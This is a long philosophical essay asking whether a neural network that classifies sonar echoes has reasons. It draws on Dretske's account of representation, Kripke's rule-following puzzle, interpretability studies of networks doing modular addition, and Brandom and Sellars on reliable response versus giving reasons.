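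Dretske's answer depends on distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a house where the garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The triggering cause is the warmth, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat and closes a circuit. The structuring cause is whatever made the thermostat control the garage door and not the furnace, perhaps the owner's wish to let the dog out in warm weather. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

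His main example is a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, though at first it has no effect on pressing. Because pressing pays only in the light, that state gradually comes to cause pressing. The argument can be set out as follows, where C is an internal state, F a condition in the world and M an output:

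1. C indicates F, which means roughly that C tends to occur when F holds.
2. Learning gave C control over M because C indicated F.
3. Whatever gave C control over M helps to explain why C now produces M and not some other output.
4. So the fact that C indicated F helps to explain why C produces M.
5. A state that gains control over an output because it indicates F thereby acquires the function of indicating F, and so represents F.

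Dretske concludes that C is a simple belief, and that what it represents is relevant to what the animal does.

Training the sonar network fits premises 1 and 2 rather well. Take the weight w from a hidden unit to the cylinder output. If h is the hidden unit's activation, and y and d are again the output's actual and correct activations, backpropagation changes the weight by

Δw = ε Σ (d − y) y(1 − y) h

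where the sum runs over the training echoes. Suppose there are only four echoes and y is 0.5 for all of them. For each cylinder echo, (d − y) y(1 − y) is then 0.125, and for each rock echo it is −0.125. If h is 0.9 and 0.8 for the cylinder echoes and 0.3 and 0.2 for the rock echoes, the sum is 0.125 × (1.7 − 0.5) = 0.15, and the weight rises. If h is the same for all four echoes, the sum is zero. The weight therefore rises because the unit is more active for cylinders than for rocks, which is much what premise 2 requires.

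Training adjusts the network's existing connections and adds no new ones. Lockery and Stich argue that this makes no difference to Dretske's account, which requires that one connection grow stronger than others because of what its neuron indicates. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, conditioning likewise strengthens existing connections between touch-sensitive neurons and the neurons that withdraw the gill.

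The definition of "indicates" matters more. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, takes Dretske to mean that C guarantees F under fixed background conditions, whereas Lockery and Stich require only a strong correlation. The weight in the example rises even though C does not guarantee F, so the argument applies to the network only under the weaker definition. Unlike the rat's training, backpropagation also changes the weights leading into the hidden unit. It partly builds the indicator while giving it control, so what the unit indicates can change from one sweep to the next.

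### The labels, the history and the duplicate

One objection is that people supplied the labels. Lockery and Stich note that a thermostat's wiring tells us little about how representation arises in nature, because an engineer with beliefs and goals wired it. Gorman and Sejnowski likewise decided which echoes should count as "cylinder". If they had swapped the labels, the sum in the example would have been −0.15, and the same activity would have counted towards "rock". Strictly, then, the weight rises because the unit's activity occurs with a particular label, and that label corresponds to metal only because the echoes were labelled correctly.

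A defender of Dretske can reply that an experimenter also chose when the rat would get food. Nobody chose which internal state would gain control in either case. This seems to me a good reply about premise 2, but the comparison is weaker for desire.

Ludwig explains that Dretske identifies a desire for food with the rat's tendency to form links that lead to food. The network's nearest equivalent is the measure of error. But the designers chose that measure, and it belongs to the training procedure, so the trained network has no desire that correct outputs would satisfy.

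It is also unclear what the hidden state represents. Lockery and Stich give the example of a bird that learns to avoid monarch butterflies after eating some that taste foul. The bird then also avoids viceroys, which look similar but are harmless. Its internal state correlates with foul-tasting monarchs, with monarchs in general, and with monarchs and viceroys together. Under Dretske's rule, the state represents only the foul-tasting monarchs, because the bird learned from eating those. Lockery and Stich object that, under the same rule, a rat that is only sometimes fed for pressing a lever when a light flashes would represent only the flashes that go with food, though it has surely learned about the light. If the state instead represents everything that triggers it, it can never be mistaken.

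For the sonar network, this difficulty affects the claim that slow decay is the reason. A hidden unit's activity might correlate with slow decay, a narrow spread of frequencies, metal, or the one cylinder in the data. Training rewards whatever correlates with the label, so under Dretske's rule the unit seems to represent "metal" or "that cylinder" rather than "slow decay". But then the unit represents the network's conclusion, not a reason for it. A defender of the claim needs some further ground for saying that the unit represents the decay.

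Premise 3 faces a different challenge. Training may explain the network's weights without explaining why it gives a particular answer. Once the weights are fixed, they and the 60 input numbers determine the output, and the training echoes play no further part. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common complaint from critics that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not how content matters on each particular occasion. The paper defends an extension of his account to single cases.

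Ludwig's version of the complaint is sharper. By Dretske's definition, C represents F only once C has gained control over M because it indicated F, so its representing F can't explain how it gained that control. Putting the definition into the explanation gives "C causes M because C causes some movement because it indicated F". The part after the first "because" is itself an explanation, and Ludwig argues that the existence of an explanation doesn't bring about C's control. The earlier fact that C indicated F brings it about, and almost everything has indicated something in the past.

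Dretske replied, in a comment that Ludwig reports, that citing what a state represents points to the earlier facts that did the causing. Ludwig wonders why anyone would not simply cite those facts. For a network, we lose little by doing so. "This weight is high because the unit was more active for cylinders during training" is a true and useful explanation, and it explains why this activity leads to "metal" and not "rock", which the arithmetic does not. But it doesn't imply that the network answered in the light of anything.

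Ludwig also objects that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may shout, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. A hidden unit in the sonar network has fixed connections to two outputs. Dretske's simple picture of one state gaining control over one output therefore fits the unit better than it fits a person, but the fixed connections also make the unit very different from an ordinary belief.

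The hardest case for any account based on history is a duplicate without one. Ludwig asks us to imagine discovering that someone has existed for exactly five minutes. We would still explain what he did by citing his reasons, although no learning had shaped him. Now imagine that a computer fills a 12-unit sonar network with random weights and, by an absurd coincidence, all 744 match those of a trained network. The two networks give the same answer to every echo. On Dretske's account, states in the trained network represent something and the same states in the lucky one represent nothing. (Copying the weights from one machine to another would not produce such a case, since the copy has its weights because of the original's training.)

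One reply is that the example assumes what it is supposed to prove, that a creature with no history can have thoughts. Ludwig answers that we understand the example easily, which is some evidence that thought does not require Dretske's sort of history. A stronger reply compares reasons with biological functions. Ruth Millikan's *Explanation in Biopsychology* explores the view that psychological categories are categories of function, and that evolutionary history, not present dispositions, fixes function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. A lump of tissue that formed by chance might pump blood just as well without having any function.

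This reply is plausible about functions, but the difficulty remains for the responsiveness reading, which combines two claims. The first is that the network responds to slow decay *because* it is evidence. This is partly a claim about how the response arose, and it is false of the lucky network. The second is that the network adjusts when other evidence outweighs or cancels the decay. This is a claim about what the network would do now, and it is as true of the lucky network as of the trained one. Training can also produce a network that satisfies the first claim but largely fails the second. A network trained on clean recordings may learn to treat slow decay as evidence of metal because the two went together in training, and continue to do so when the recorder makes every echo die away slowly.

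## Following a rule and merely fitting one

A network that answers "metal" whenever an echo dies away slowly, even when the recording equipment causes the slow decay, behaves as if it followed a rule, but something can fit a rule without following it. A planet travels along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, as Kepler's first law says, but if a passing star pulled it off that path, it would not have made a mistake. A chess player, by contrast, moves her bishops only along diagonals because the rules require it. She can state the rule, object when her opponent breaks it, and take back her own move if she breaks it by accident.

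### Fitting, guiding and something in between

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, called these two conditions fitting and guiding. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it truly. A rule guides behaviour only if the rule helps to cause the behaviour, and Quine thought this required the person to know the rule and be able to state it. He imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English from different grammars, which classify exactly the same sentences as well formed. The boys end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit the speech of all of them, but each grammar guides only the boys who were taught it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers, who mostly learned no grammar.

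Noam Chomsky held that native speakers follow one particular set of rules, though they cannot state it. Quine asked what evidence could show this. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Speakers' acceptance of the sentence fits both grammars, and asking them for its real parts does not help if nobody has explained what makes a part real. Quine allowed that speakers' other dispositions might decide between the grammars, such as which transformations of the sentence they accept. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King says most philosophers believe that Chomsky answered this challenge, but argues that he did not.

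Wilfrid Sellars described a different middle category, called pattern-governed behaviour. In a 1974 passage that Auerbach quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, Sellars says that such behaviour shows a pattern because training has reinforced the tendencies that fit the pattern and extinguished those that do not. The learner need not intend to produce the pattern. A small child may say "table" only when she sees a table because her parents praised her for doing so and corrected her when she called a chair a table. Only her parents have the rule in mind, but it still helps to explain what she says, whereas Kepler's law does not help to explain how the planet moves.

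The sonar network seems to belong here, since backpropagation reinforced whatever brought its answers closer to the labels. But Gorman and Sejnowski labelled the echoes by the rule "answer 'cylinder' for echoes from the cylinder", and nobody had a rule about slow decay in mind.

It can be hard to name the pattern a network has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network that Rumelhart and McClelland trained in 1986 on the past tenses of 460 English verbs, most of them regular. It did fairly well on new verbs, and partway through training it produced forms like "broked", as children do, as if it were applying the rule "add -ed" too widely. Pinker and Prince pointed out that the network did badly on some new regular verbs, and concluded that networks have trouble with general rules. Both observations depend on comparing the network's outputs with English. "Broked" is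 a mistake if the network ought to produce English past tenses, but the network's outputs at that stage also fit some other, stranger rule perfectly.

### Plus and quus

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the general problem in his *Philosophical Investigations*. He wrote that no rule could determine a course of action, because every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule. Saul Kripke turned this into a detailed argument in 1982, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* goes through its steps.

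Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that her memory is sound. But all her past answers fit both plus and quus, so he asks for a fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus. That fact has to rule out quus and make 125 the answer she *ought* to give, given what she meant.

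She might say she was following an instruction for adding two numbers, which was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant quount, which matches counting for all the heaps she has dealt with so far. Any further instruction that explained "count" would itself need interpreting.

A more promising answer appeals to her dispositions. She has never added 68 and 57, but she would have said 125 if asked, so facts about what she would do go beyond what she has done. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so her dispositions fit plus no better than they fit a function that gives 5 for those numbers. As Boghossian (1989) puts it in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, meaning plus implies endless truths about how she ought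 to use the sign.

Her defender can say that she would give the right sum if she had unlimited time and memory. But nobody knows what a person with such an enlarged brain would do, and she might go mad. If the defender also says that she would carry out her intention to add, he assumes what the sceptic asked him to establish.

Mistakes are a bigger problem for the view that someone's dispositions determine what he means. Someone might always answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would like to say that he means plus and gets these sums wrong, but on this view he means a function that gives exactly those answers, so he gets nothing wrong. Kripke's main objection is the more general one that meaning is supposed to settle what someone should say, and a disposition is only a fact about what he will say.

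*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) sets out Kripke's argument, from a 1984 lecture, that inspecting a calculator's mechanism does not settle which function it computes. Let nultiplication be the function that gives the product of two numbers if both are below some enormous number N, and zero otherwise. Any real calculator will run out of memory or wear out before it reaches N, so its outputs fit both multiplication and nultiplication. It does not help to say that the calculator multiplies because it would give the product if it never malfunctioned. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and no physical property of the machine determines what it is supposed to do. A device that gave zero for inputs of N or more would be malfunctioning if it was supposed to multiply, but not if it was supposed to nultiply.

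People seldom notice this because everyone knows what a calculator's designers intended. Burgess explains that if the same device fell from the sky, we could say only that it malfunctions relative to one program or another.

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concluded that no fact about a person considered in isolation makes it true that she means addition by "plus", though we may still say that she does if her answers agree with ours often enough. Many philosophers reject this conclusion, and some still defend the view that her dispositions determine what she means. But even someone who doubts the conclusion can accept the more modest point that a complete list of the answers a system gives, and would give, does not identify which of them, if any, are mistakes.

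### What counts as a mistake for the sonar network

The sonar network with 12 hidden units has 744 weights. Each of its 14 hidden and output units also has a bias, a number added to the unit's total before the squeezing. That makes 758 adjustable numbers, compared with 104 training echoes in the balanced split.

The count suggests that many functions give the same answers to all 104 echoes, and a small change to the weights proves it. The trained network's output for each of those echoes lies at least slightly to one side of the cut-off between "cylinder" and "rock", so an experimenter can change a weight slightly without changing any of the 104 answers. This generally shifts the boundary between the two answers, so the new network classifies some possible echoes differently. A sonar version of quus can differ much more. It might answer as the trained network does, except that it answers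 "rock" whenever the lowest frequency band holds more energy than it did in any training echo.

The network's case is clearer than the woman's in one way. Its weights determine an output for every possible list of 60 numbers, so there is little doubt about which function it computes, as long as the hardware works. But that function cannot also be the standard for whether its outputs are correct. On the balanced split, such networks misclassified about 10 of the 104 test echoes on average, yet no network, trained or untrained, ever makes a mistake when measured against the function its own weights compute.

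The labels set a standard that the network can fail to meet, but they don't fully specify it. They fit the rules "separate metal cylinders from rocks", "separate mines from rocks" and "separate this cylinder from this rock" equally well. These rules disagree about an echo from a different metal cylinder that is not a mine. Gorman and Sejnowski could say which rule they had in mind, but nobody could learn it from the labelled echoes.

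Training does not settle which of the three rules the network follows. In Sellars's terms, a pattern governs the network's behaviour if training reinforced conformity to it. All three rules agree on the 104 training echoes, so training reinforced conformity to all of them equally. Training did produce one particular set of weights, but this was partly due to the random starting weights, which have nothing to do with echoes.

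Choosing the simplest rule doesn't work either. Kripke considered this suggestion for "plus" and replied that we may use simplicity to choose between hypotheses about a fact, but not to say what the fact is. An engineer who assumes that the network follows the simplest rule may predict its answers well, but she has not yet said what would make an answer wrong.

### Networks that add by rotation

The discussion so far considers only the network's inputs and outputs. Quine's two groups of schoolboys differed in the procedure behind their speech, and an investigator can look for the same kind of difference inside a network.

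The best-studied cases are networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers.

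The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but still did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 sweeps through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 percent. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Like quus and plus, the early and late versions of the network agree on every example already checked, here the training pairs, and disagree elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the late version adds. It places each number on a circle, turning a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. It then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

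cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This amounts to adding the two angles. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

With a single circle of frequency 1, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours about 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, while an answer off by one scores about −2.

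Interventions also support this account. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network's accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other 95 percent of frequencies slightly improved its performance. They also found that the rotation procedure had formed before the sudden improvement, while the network still relied partly on memorised answers. The improvement came as training removed the memorised part. For a while, neither memorisation nor rotation alone fully described what the network did.

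Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that similar networks can learn a different procedure. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared two designs. One had ordinary attention, which lets a transformer vary how much it takes from each part of the input, and the other had attention fixed at a constant value. They concluded that the network with ordinary attention added angles, a method they named the Clock algorithm, and that the other used what they called the Pizza algorithm.

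The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face with 0 at an angle of 0°, 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°. The point halfway between them lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°, which is half the angle for 1. The midpoint for 0 and 1 lies in the same direction, only further out. In general, the midpoints for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint belongs to. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre itself. As a result, the score includes an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are:

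Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores from each circle alone, and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. When Zhong and colleagues reduced both networks to one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain distances between the inputs, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

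These results partly answer Quine. Two networks that give the same sums can behave differently when an experimenter removes part of each, and that difference is evidence about their procedures that the sums alone do not provide. A network could therefore carry out one of two equivalent procedures without being able to state either. But this satisfies only the causal half of what Quine meant by guidance, because nothing in these experiments suggests that the networks *know* a rule.

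Researchers now dispute whether Clock and Pizza are different procedures. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number is 10. In the networks, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together single out one. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to the same search method written in different ways by two programmers.

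Largely the same group later went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at all the neurons of one frequency together. In the supposed Clock network, the neurons' inputs formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza network, rather than the bare circle that the Clock algorithm requires. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

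The two papers challenge Zhong and colleagues in different ways. If Clock and Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, the networks can share that algorithm and still carry it out differently, so whether they follow the same procedure depends on the level of description. The finding about the disc concerns the lower level, how the networks carry out the algorithm, and there further measurements of the same networks can show who is right.

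### How many explanations fit one network

Even at a fixed level of description, more than one explanation may pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

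They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its answers when run alone, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement each one. This test was stricter because changing a step of the algorithm and changing the matching activity in the network had to have the same effect on the answer. They still found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

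Part of the problem is that a unit's activation can take many values, while a gate's output is only 0 or 1. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both its inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If the investigator counts activations above 0.2 as 1 and the rest as 0, the unit is an OR gate. If she raises the threshold to 0.6, the same unit is an AND gate.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but no network in the main experiments had exactly one circuit interpretation. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem of multiple interpretations might not carry over to large language models. But they think anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why.

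An engineer who only wants to predict and control the network may not need a unique explanation, but someone who wants to know which procedure produced a given answer does. Stricter tests could help. Showing that a circuit gives the right answers on its own establishes only what that part of the network could do. If the whole network gives the same answers with that part removed, it was at most a backup. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the components it leaves out. This would presumably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but it is less clear that it would decide between AND and OR in the example above.

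In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) looked for a similar problem in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Mahale ran circuit-finding software under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and turned each circuit into a short standard statement about how the model does the task. Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common located it in the late layers.

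Mahale tested whether different circuits carry out the same computation, in which case it would matter little which one the software finds. What the circuits did was almost uncorrelated. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, so the software does find something. The study covers one model and one task, and it is better evidence that present tools are unreliable than that the model has no definite procedure.

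### The procedure a network carries out and the one it ought to carry out

With better tests, internal evidence may show which procedure a network carries out, once the investigator has chosen a level of description, but not which procedure it ought to carry out. A network might add modulo 113 by rotation but have one extra component that makes it answer 5 when the inputs are 68 and 57. An investigator could find this component, remove it, and see the answer change to 12, which is correct because 125 − 113 = 12. She would then know exactly how the network produces its answers. But she could still describe it either as a faulty adder or as a device that works perfectly and computes something like quus, since the weights are the same under both descriptions.

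The same holds for the memorised answers in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. They call the stage when training removed these answers "cleanup", which makes sense because the task was to add any two numbers. If the task had been to reproduce the training pairs, the memorised answers would not have needed cleaning up.

Sellars distinguished rules that tell an agent what to do from rules of criticism, which state how a thing ought to be. For example, a clock ought to strike on the hour, but it cannot obey a rule, so its owner is responsible for repairing it if it strikes late. "The sonar network ought to answer 'cylinder' for echoes from metal cylinders" is also a rule of criticism. Gorman and Sejnowski could apply it by comparing the network's answers with the labels and changing the training if the two did not match.

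Adding a component that checks a network's sums would not give the network its own standard of correctness. If a second component checked each sum by subtraction and corrected the first component when the two disagreed, the network might become more accurate. But the second component could also have a fault, or could compute a function that matches subtraction only for the numbers anyone has tried. The instruction to count marbles could not show that the woman meant plus for the same reason.

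## Reliable response and the practice of giving reasons

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom think that having reasons depends on taking part in exchanges where people correct each other and answer corrections. If someone adds badly, for example, other people can correct her, and she can answer them, perhaps by redoing the sum and finding the mistake in theirs. Someone who is reliably right but cannot say how is an awkward case for this view, and is also the nearest human equivalent of the sonar network.

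### Experts who cannot say how they know

In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom imagines an archaeologist who can tell Toltec potsherds from Aztec ones by looking at them, without knowing what she goes by. She distrusts these first impressions, so she examines every sherd under a microscope and tests it chemically before she reports anything. But her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are nearly always right. Brandom thinks they can reasonably say that she knew a sherd was Toltec before she tested it. At that point she could not have justified her belief, even by saying that she is usually right, because she did not believe she was reliable.

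Brandom's name for such cases comes from blindsight. Some people with brain injuries say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when pressed to guess what is there, they do better than chance. Philosophers imagine a person with super-blindsight, who would guess so well that he would find himself believing, correctly, that there was a cross on his left.

The remaining case, that of chicken-sexers, seems to come from real life. They sort newly hatched chicks by sex for the egg industry, supposedly without knowing how. Brandom adds that he has heard they think they go by sight but actually go by smell.

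*The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) describes the skill differently. In this account, the expert looks at the chick's rear end, and smell plays no part. Poultry owners used to wait five or six weeks for adult feathers to show the sex, until people in the 1920s discovered a visible difference in day-old chicks. A Japanese school then began teaching the skill in two-year courses. Students see rare and confusing examples, and their teachers point out which cues to look for. Untrained people do only slightly better than chance, probably because they take a prominent bead as a sign of a male, and it is a weak one.

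A trained sexer has therefore learned some reasons, and for an easy chick he could presumably point to the feature that shows its sex. But experts sort around a thousand chicks an hour and often cannot explain a particular decision. One said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Even he could have cited his track record as a reason. Real chicken-sexers are therefore poor examples of people with no reasons to offer, and Brandom's argument depends more on the archaeologist he invented.

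Horsey thinks that experts respond to individual cues even when a decision feels as if it was made at a glance. His best evidence comes from reading. When experimenters asked "Is it a flower?" and then showed the word "rows", people often said yes. This suggests that they were turning the letters into sounds, although most readers feel that they recognise whole words. He also points out that people cannot say on what basis they classify something as a chair or a tiger.

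If he is right, people often cannot name the feature that determined a judgement, so the sonar network's inability to name its features does not distinguish it from a person looking at a chair. But the person knows much more about chairs, for example that a chair is furniture, that it will probably bear her weight, and that she might mistake a stage prop for one.

### What an observer needs besides a reliable response

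In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom attributes to Sellars the view that observing something takes two abilities. One is reliable differential response, a stable tendency to respond differently to different kinds of thing. A thermometer has this ability, and so does a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others. Someone could train a parrot to squawk "That's red" exactly when a person would say it.

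The other ability is to take part in what Sellars called the game of giving and asking for reasons. The parrot does not treat "red" as implying "coloured", as following from "scarlet" or as ruling out "green". A person who says "That's red" endorses a claim and so takes responsibility for it. Others can use the claim as a premise and can ask her to justify it. On this account, she understands the claim because she knows what follows from it, what would support it and what it excludes.

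Brandom compares a two-year-old and a five-year-old who each announce that the house is on fire. The two-year-old can say the sentence but does not know what would be evidence for it or what it commits him to. When the five-year-old says it, the adults ask how she knows and what she thinks they should do.

In another case about potsherds, he suggests that a trainer might teach him to put every Toltec sherd in a pile called "ping" and every Aztec sherd in a pile called "pong", though he had neither concept. Renaming the piles "Toltec" and "Aztec" would not give him the concepts, and he would still have only a habit of sorting. The archaeologist cannot justify her first impression, but she has a belief about the sherd because she knows what it is for a sherd to be Toltec.

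Sellars's example of a tie seller shows what the ability to give reasons adds to a response. John can tell green ties from blue ones until he installs electric lights in his shop, which make some blue ties look green to him. Once he discovers this, he still feels inclined to call such a tie green, but he doesn't endorse that response and says only that the tie looks green. The lighting is an undercutting defeater, like the tint in Anna's window.

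Bird-watchers treat their own quick impressions with similar caution. Horsey reports that many can identify a distant bird by its general look, or "jizz", but generally want the identification confirmed. Once, a large crowd gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came close, it turned out to be a common species without its tail.

Sellars's account also bears on a difficulty with Dretske's, that training does not settle whether a hidden unit represents slow decay, metal or the one cylinder in the data. Brandom describes a physicist who looks into a cloud chamber and reports a mu meson, a subatomic particle. His report follows a chain of events that reliably occur together, including the particle, a hooked trail of vapour and an image on his retina. It is a report of a mu meson because of what he would infer from it, for instance that the thing is much smaller than a finger,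 which is not true of the trail. If someone challenges the report, he can make the safer claim that there is a hooked trail, and cite that as his reason.

Brandom groups animals with thermostats because neither can apply concepts in his sense. Anyone who thinks a dog can believe there is a cat up the tree will find his standard too demanding. One could accept that making a claim requires the ability to give reasons, but allow for simpler beliefs that don't require it. The sonar network might then have a simple belief about an echo, but only if some other account, such as Dretske's, could show that it has beliefs at all.

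### Why reliability might not be enough

Reliabilism is the view that a true belief amounts to knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Brandom accepts that this is sometimes so, as with the archaeologist, but denies that reliability can take over the work that philosophers have usually given to reasons. His argument in *Articulating Reasons* can be laid out in six steps:

1. A true belief produced by a reliable process can be knowledge even if the believer cannot justify it.
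2. It is essential to a belief that it can serve as a premise and as a conclusion in reasoning.
3. If the members of a community could never give reasons for anything, it is at best unclear that they would have beliefs.
4. So a belief for which the believer can offer no reason must be an exception among beliefs for which people can offer reasons.
5. So knowledge without justification must be an exception too.
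6. So reliability cannot replace reasons, either in explaining knowledge or in explaining how a belief differs from the reading on an instrument.

Brandom thinks we can easily imagine the opposite community, whose members believe something only when they think they can justify it. He relies mainly on this difference between the two communities to argue that reasons, rather than reliability, are basic.

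Some critics reply to step 4 that such beliefs are not rare. A survivor of sexual violence, for example, may be reliably right about what happened to her but unable to defend her belief, because she has blocked out the details. This weakens the suggestion that super-blindsight is a curiosity, but it does not refute the step as Brandom intends it, because the survivor can give reasons for most of her other beliefs.

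Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, finds a gap between steps 4 and 5. To offer a reason, someone needs only to believe one thing and think that it supports another. For the belief to be justified, Zalabardo also requires that the reason be true and really support the belief, and that the person be entitled both to the reason and to the view that it supports the belief. Suppose a man believes, correctly, that his neighbour is drinking water, because he thinks she never drinks alcohol. If she in fact drinks heavily, he has a reason to offer but no justification. He also lacks justification if she never drinks alcohol but he believes this only because he read it in his tea leaves.

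The members of a community might therefore be able to give reasons for nearly all their beliefs, but seldom good ones. If reliable processes had produced those beliefs, many could still be knowledge, and knowledge without justification would be common. This objection seems correct, and it means the argument can't rely on step 5.

Zalabardo acknowledges that it does not undermine steps 2 and 3. He notes that Brandom puts more weight on the difference between beliefs and instrument readings than on the analysis of knowledge. Zalabardo has argued elsewhere that this difference can also be explained without appeal to good reasons. Steps 2 and 3 are also the ones that matter for the sonar network, because its answers can amount to knowledge only if they express beliefs.

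### Reliable among which cases?

Brandom also argues that the facts often don't settle whether someone is reliable. A man with good eyesight looks at a barn and believes that it is a barn. He doesn't know that it is the only real one in a county with 999 facades that look just like barns. He seems unreliable there, since any of the facades would have fooled him. But the other 99 counties in the state have only real barns, the rest of the country has mostly facades, and real barns outnumber facades in the world as a whole.

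Suppose every county has a total of 1,000 barns and facades, and the other 49 states are the same size as the observer's state and have the same mix of barns and facades as his county. Then the share of things he would call barns that are barns is 0.1 percent in his county, 99 percent in his state, and about 2 percent in the country. Brandom says that nothing in the world makes one of these areas the right one to count, and that the choice depends on people's interests.

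Zalabardo replies that we should count all the facades but give more weight to those the man is more likely to face. He measures the risk of error by the probability that the man believes there is a barn in front of him when there is none:

P(believes "barn" | no barn) = P(believes "barn" | facade) × P(facade | no barn) + P(believes "barn" | nothing like a barn) × P(nothing like a barn | no barn)

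Suppose a facade always fools him and an empty field never does. The risk is then the probability that he is in front of a facade, given that he is not in front of a barn. Suppose also that when he is somewhere without a barn, there is a 90 percent chance that he is in his own county, a 9.9 percent chance that he is elsewhere in the state, and a 0.1 percent chance that he is outside the state. If half of the places without barns in his county have facades, none in the rest of the state do, and half of those outside the state do, the risk is 0.45 + 0 + 0.0005, or about 45 percent. Removing every facade outside the state would reduce the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, so the estimate can leave out distant facades.

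This works if there is a definite probability that the man will be in each place. Sherrilyn Roush, who also explains knowledge by such probabilities, asks which facts we should hold fixed when calculating them. She describes a palaeontologist who knows that a certain dinosaur was a vegetarian. The palaeontologist might have become a taxi driver and never thought about the dinosaur, so the probability that she would believe it was a vegetarian, given that it was, is tiny.

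Zalabardo holds only the laws of nature fixed, and avoids the problem by using a ratio:

P(believes p | p is true) / P(believes p | p is false)

The possibility that she might have driven a taxi lowers the top and bottom of the ratio by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. It is less clear how this fits with his treatment of the barns, because if only the laws of nature are fixed, the man seems no more likely to stand in his own county than anywhere else.

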